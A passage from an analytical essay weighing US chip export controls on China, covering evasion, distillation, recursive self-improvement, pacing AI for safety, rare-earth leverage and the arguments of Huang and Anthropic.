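Huang told Patel that the controls had accelerated China's chip industry, and pointed to Huawei's record year. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told a House committee that Chinese leaders' statements and actions showed Beijing struggling with a large and growing American advantage. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executive has a reason to stress the shortage, but would probably not want American chips so much if Chinese ones were good enough.

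Evasion is a more serious objection than Chinese production. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards for AI this year because these cards fall just below the American limits. But enforcement can have a large effect. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

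Applying the Institute for Progress's scale to Rhodium Group's scenarios implies that strict enforcement would add about two and a half months to the American lead in 2027, compared with a policy of letting China rent chips. In 2030 it would add between two and a half and six months, depending on how well Chinese chip factories do. These estimates are rough because Rhodium Group counts all compute, while the scale is meant for training compute.

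Ending distillation would lengthen the US lead by about six and a half months, at least as much as stricter chip controls would in any of these cases. The lead would then be about 13 months, the lower end of Anthropic's range. A lead of 24 months, the upper end, would require a compute advantage of about 170 to 1 even without distillation. Reaching the upper end therefore depends on AI speeding up its own development, which is part of the next premise.

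### Premise 3: a lead of months matters

AI developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next models. This is called recursive self-improvement, and in its full form a model would build its successor without human help. Rhodium Group says the full form is not yet possible but may be near, and considers the main question in the whole debate to be whether it would give the country in front a decisive lead or have gradual effects. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement.

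Faster progress does not by itself make a lead last. Suppose American developers reach the point where AI triples the speed of research, and Chinese developers reach it six months later. In those six months the Americans make progress that would have taken 18 months at the old rate, so the gap in ability triples. But then Chinese research speeds up as well, and China is still six months behind in calendar time.

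The delay grows only if Chinese research speeds up less than American research. If Chinese research speed doubled instead of tripling, because Chinese laboratories had fewer chips on which to run their AI researchers, China would fall another three months behind for every six months of American progress. Anthropic's claim that a compute advantage compounds into a durable lead rests on this mechanism. American companies might also keep self-improving models to themselves, which would leave Chinese developers little to copy.

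Critics doubt that such a lead would bring lasting power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that American policy came to be based on fear of the "unspecified advantages" China might gain by being first to build artificial general intelligence. The objection is fair, because supporters of the controls describe the lead much more precisely than they describe what a government would do with it. ChinaTalk expects first-mover advantages in software to be short-lived, since an army shocked by AI cyberattacks can isolate its networks. A rival could also steal a finished model and close the gap overnight.

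Even a short lead can help defenders, however. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month than it had in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, attackers might have found those bugs before Mozilla did.

Huang's case is strongest if no lead in AI is decisive. Suppose that AI improves steadily for decades, without runaway self-improvement. The United States would then have each advance about half a year before China, an ordinary commercial and military advantage. Controls would still limit how many models China could run, but yearly lost sales and mineral shortages would weigh more heavily against them, and market share abroad would matter more.

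#### Slowing down safely

Another reason Amodei wants the lead is to let American developers slow down without China overtaking them. Amodei's September essay called for "pacing", or holding back improvements in AI until safety work catches up, and estimated that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeats that the United States should seek safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

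Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the second essay proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has put off training its own next model by at least six weeks. If China kept going, a 90-day wait would use up almost half of a lead of six and a half months, but less than a quarter of a 13-month lead.

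ChinaTalk argues that the United States would lose less than this by slowing down. If American companies held back their models for longer, Chinese laboratories would also have to wait longer to learn from them. Because each step in ability takes several times more compute, American laboratories could give up half their compute and lose only about three months on the institute's scale. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. This supports pacing but makes tighter controls less necessary, since a country that loses little by slowing down doesn't need such a long lead first.

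The bigger weakness is that the government may not use the time for safety. Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, while he was White House adviser on AI, said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts". People who accept that reasoning would use a longer lead to go faster. The pacing argument therefore supports tighter controls only if they come with rules at home, which is how Amodei presents it.

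Chinese reactions suggest that Chinese laboratories also have little reason to join a slowdown that keeps them behind. According to Alberto, the Global Times called pacing an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep China out of global AI governance. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, discussing an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause, stressed that laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, with verification. But limited cooperation has continued under the controls. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

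### Premise 4: the gain is worth the cost

The best evidence against this premise is that Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, about six weeks after issuing it, in return for China's suspension of its new rare earth rules. The American government evidently decided that keeping this control was not worth facing those rules, and China can threaten to impose them again.

Anthropic answers only half of the objection. It points out that China's drive for self-reliance began years before the controls, but says almost nothing about minerals. On minerals, ChinaTalk argues that Congress should write the controls into law so that China would have less to gain from retaliating. This would work only if Beijing believed Congress would keep them, and carmakers without magnets can lobby Congress as well as the president.

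Suppose the United States offered to end all its controls in return for free trade in minerals. American chip factories and carmakers would get reliable supplies, and Nvidia would regain a market that Huang values at $50 billion a year. China would get the best AI chips and, for the first time, EUV lithography machines. China could stop mineral shipments the next day, but the United States could not take back the machines. So even a negotiator who cared more about minerals than about AI would have reason to trade in stages and offer the machines last.

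Chips would be safer for Washington to offer first, because they become outdated quickly. But Beijing seems to want them least. It has already turned away most of the H200s that Washington approved, so it would probably give little in return for chips alone.

The experiment also shows that chips and chip-making machines are separate questions. Someone who wants China to depend on American chips has good reason to withhold the machines that would let it make its own. People who disagree about the H200 could therefore agree on restricting machines, although the allies would still object to American pressure. ChinaTalk argues that in the Western industry only toolmakers gain from selling machines to China. Some commercial interests also favor restricting those sales. A memory chipmaker has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, according to Internet Governance Project (2026).

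### The argument for selling and trading

Internet Governance Project describes the debate as a choice between two ways of staying ahead. The United States can try to dominate world markets, or it can build a wall around its technology. The case for the first also has four premises:

1. China will have enough compute for anything Washington fears, whatever American companies do.
2. American sales would keep Chinese developers on American chips and software, and take customers from Huawei.
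3. That position is worth more to the United States than the extra compute is to China.
4. Trade and dialogue reduce the danger from Chinese AI better than withholding chips does.

Huang holds all four. Sacks argued more narrowly for selling only older chips. In July 2025 he said the United States should not sell its best chips and called the H20 "deprecated" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

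Patel pointed out that the first two premises are hard to reconcile. If China has all the compute it needs, American chips would add little, but Chinese companies would also have little reason to prefer them. Huang replied that buyers who cannot get the better product take the only one available, and that Nvidia's chips are better mainly because they are easier to program. That explains why customers want them, but easier programming also speeds up a laboratory's research, so the sales would still help Chinese AI.

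On the second premise, Patel observed that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China without preventing Chinese companies from making their own. American laboratories already run models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang said that computing platforms are much harder to leave than car brands, citing the long-lived x86 and Arm processor designs. He is probably right about most developers, who use whatever software works immediately. But the largest laboratories have the resources to switch, and DeepSeek has begun to do so.

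Making China dependent on American chips also requires Beijing to be willing to buy them, and it has not been. In December 2025, Sacks acknowledged that the Chinese government seemed to have figured out the plan to take market share from Huawei by selling "lagging" chips, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025).

Under the third premise, Huang mainly worries that Chinese open models will one day run best on Huawei chips and spread those chips to Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia. He compares this to the American telecommunications equipment industry, which he thinks policy drove out of most of the world. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* replies that the spread of American chips does not make users depend on American models, and notes that many Western companies run Chinese models on American chips. This is a strong objection to the claim that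 chip exports help the whole American industry, but a weaker one to the claim that they help its chipmakers.

Selling American chips to China could hasten the spread of Chinese chips abroad, which Huang fears. Huawei has few chips to export because it cannot meet demand at home. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese companies fill their own data centres with American chips, which frees Chinese ones for sale abroad. Beijing's present limits on American chips have the opposite effect, because they keep Huawei busy supplying the domestic market.

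On the fourth premise, Huang told Patel that treating China as an enemy was unlikely to make the world safer, and that American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use AI for. ChinaTalk calls this naive, noting that when Barack Obama and Xi tried to limit hacking, the truce lasted perhaps three months. Anthropic also supports talks but thinks they go best when the United States is far ahead. There is little evidence for either view, because the two countries have hardly begun to negotiate about AI.

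Huang has since become more cautious. In written testimony on 3 December (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he still wanted the world to build its AI on American technology, but said that Americans should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. He also admitted that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

### Facts, risks and values

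Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but not all:

| Disagreement | Type | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does extra compute keep improving AI, or is there a threshold? | Fact | Whether Chinese models fall further behind if rented chips become scarce |
| How soon can China replace American chips? | Fact | Chinese output of memory and processors in 2027 and 2028 |
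| How hard is it to leave Nvidia's software? | Fact | The quality of leading models trained on Huawei chips |
| Will self-improving AI make a lead last? | Fact, with a question of risk | Events, perhaps too late to change policy |
| How much is it worth paying to avoid an unlikely disaster? | Tolerance of risk | Nothing, since people can agree on the odds and still differ |
| Should the United States lead? | Value | Nothing in the evidence on chips |

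Huang's figure of $50 billion a year overstates the national loss from the controls, because Nvidia sells most of the chips elsewhere. Even at that cost, tighter controls that lowered the chance of a decisive Chinese lead by 5 percentage points would be worthwhile if such a lead would do more than $1 trillion of damage for each year of controls (50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000). If they lowered the chance by half a point, the damage would have to exceed $10 trillion. Huang accused Patel of arguing from extremes, but many people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The same reasoning applies to the case against tighter controls, because a cut-off of rare earths is also an unlikely and very costly event.

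Some objections to selling chips do not depend on who leads. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* mentions military, intelligence and repressive uses that Americans would not want their technology to assist. Someone who holds this view would refuse to sell chips for surveillance in Xinjiang even if Huawei could supply the same chips the next day. Huang's argument that China would get the computing power anyway does not rebut this objection, because the objection is to taking part.

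Anthropic's whole case rests on the judgement that democracies should set the rules for AI. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), senators of both parties give security the same priority as Anthropic does. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang that the race was "not simply about market share". China's commerce ministry sees the same controls as interference in normal trade. People who distrust both governments may care less about which one leads than about whether either will slow down. They could support the controls as a way to gain time for safety, or oppose them for making the rivalry worse.
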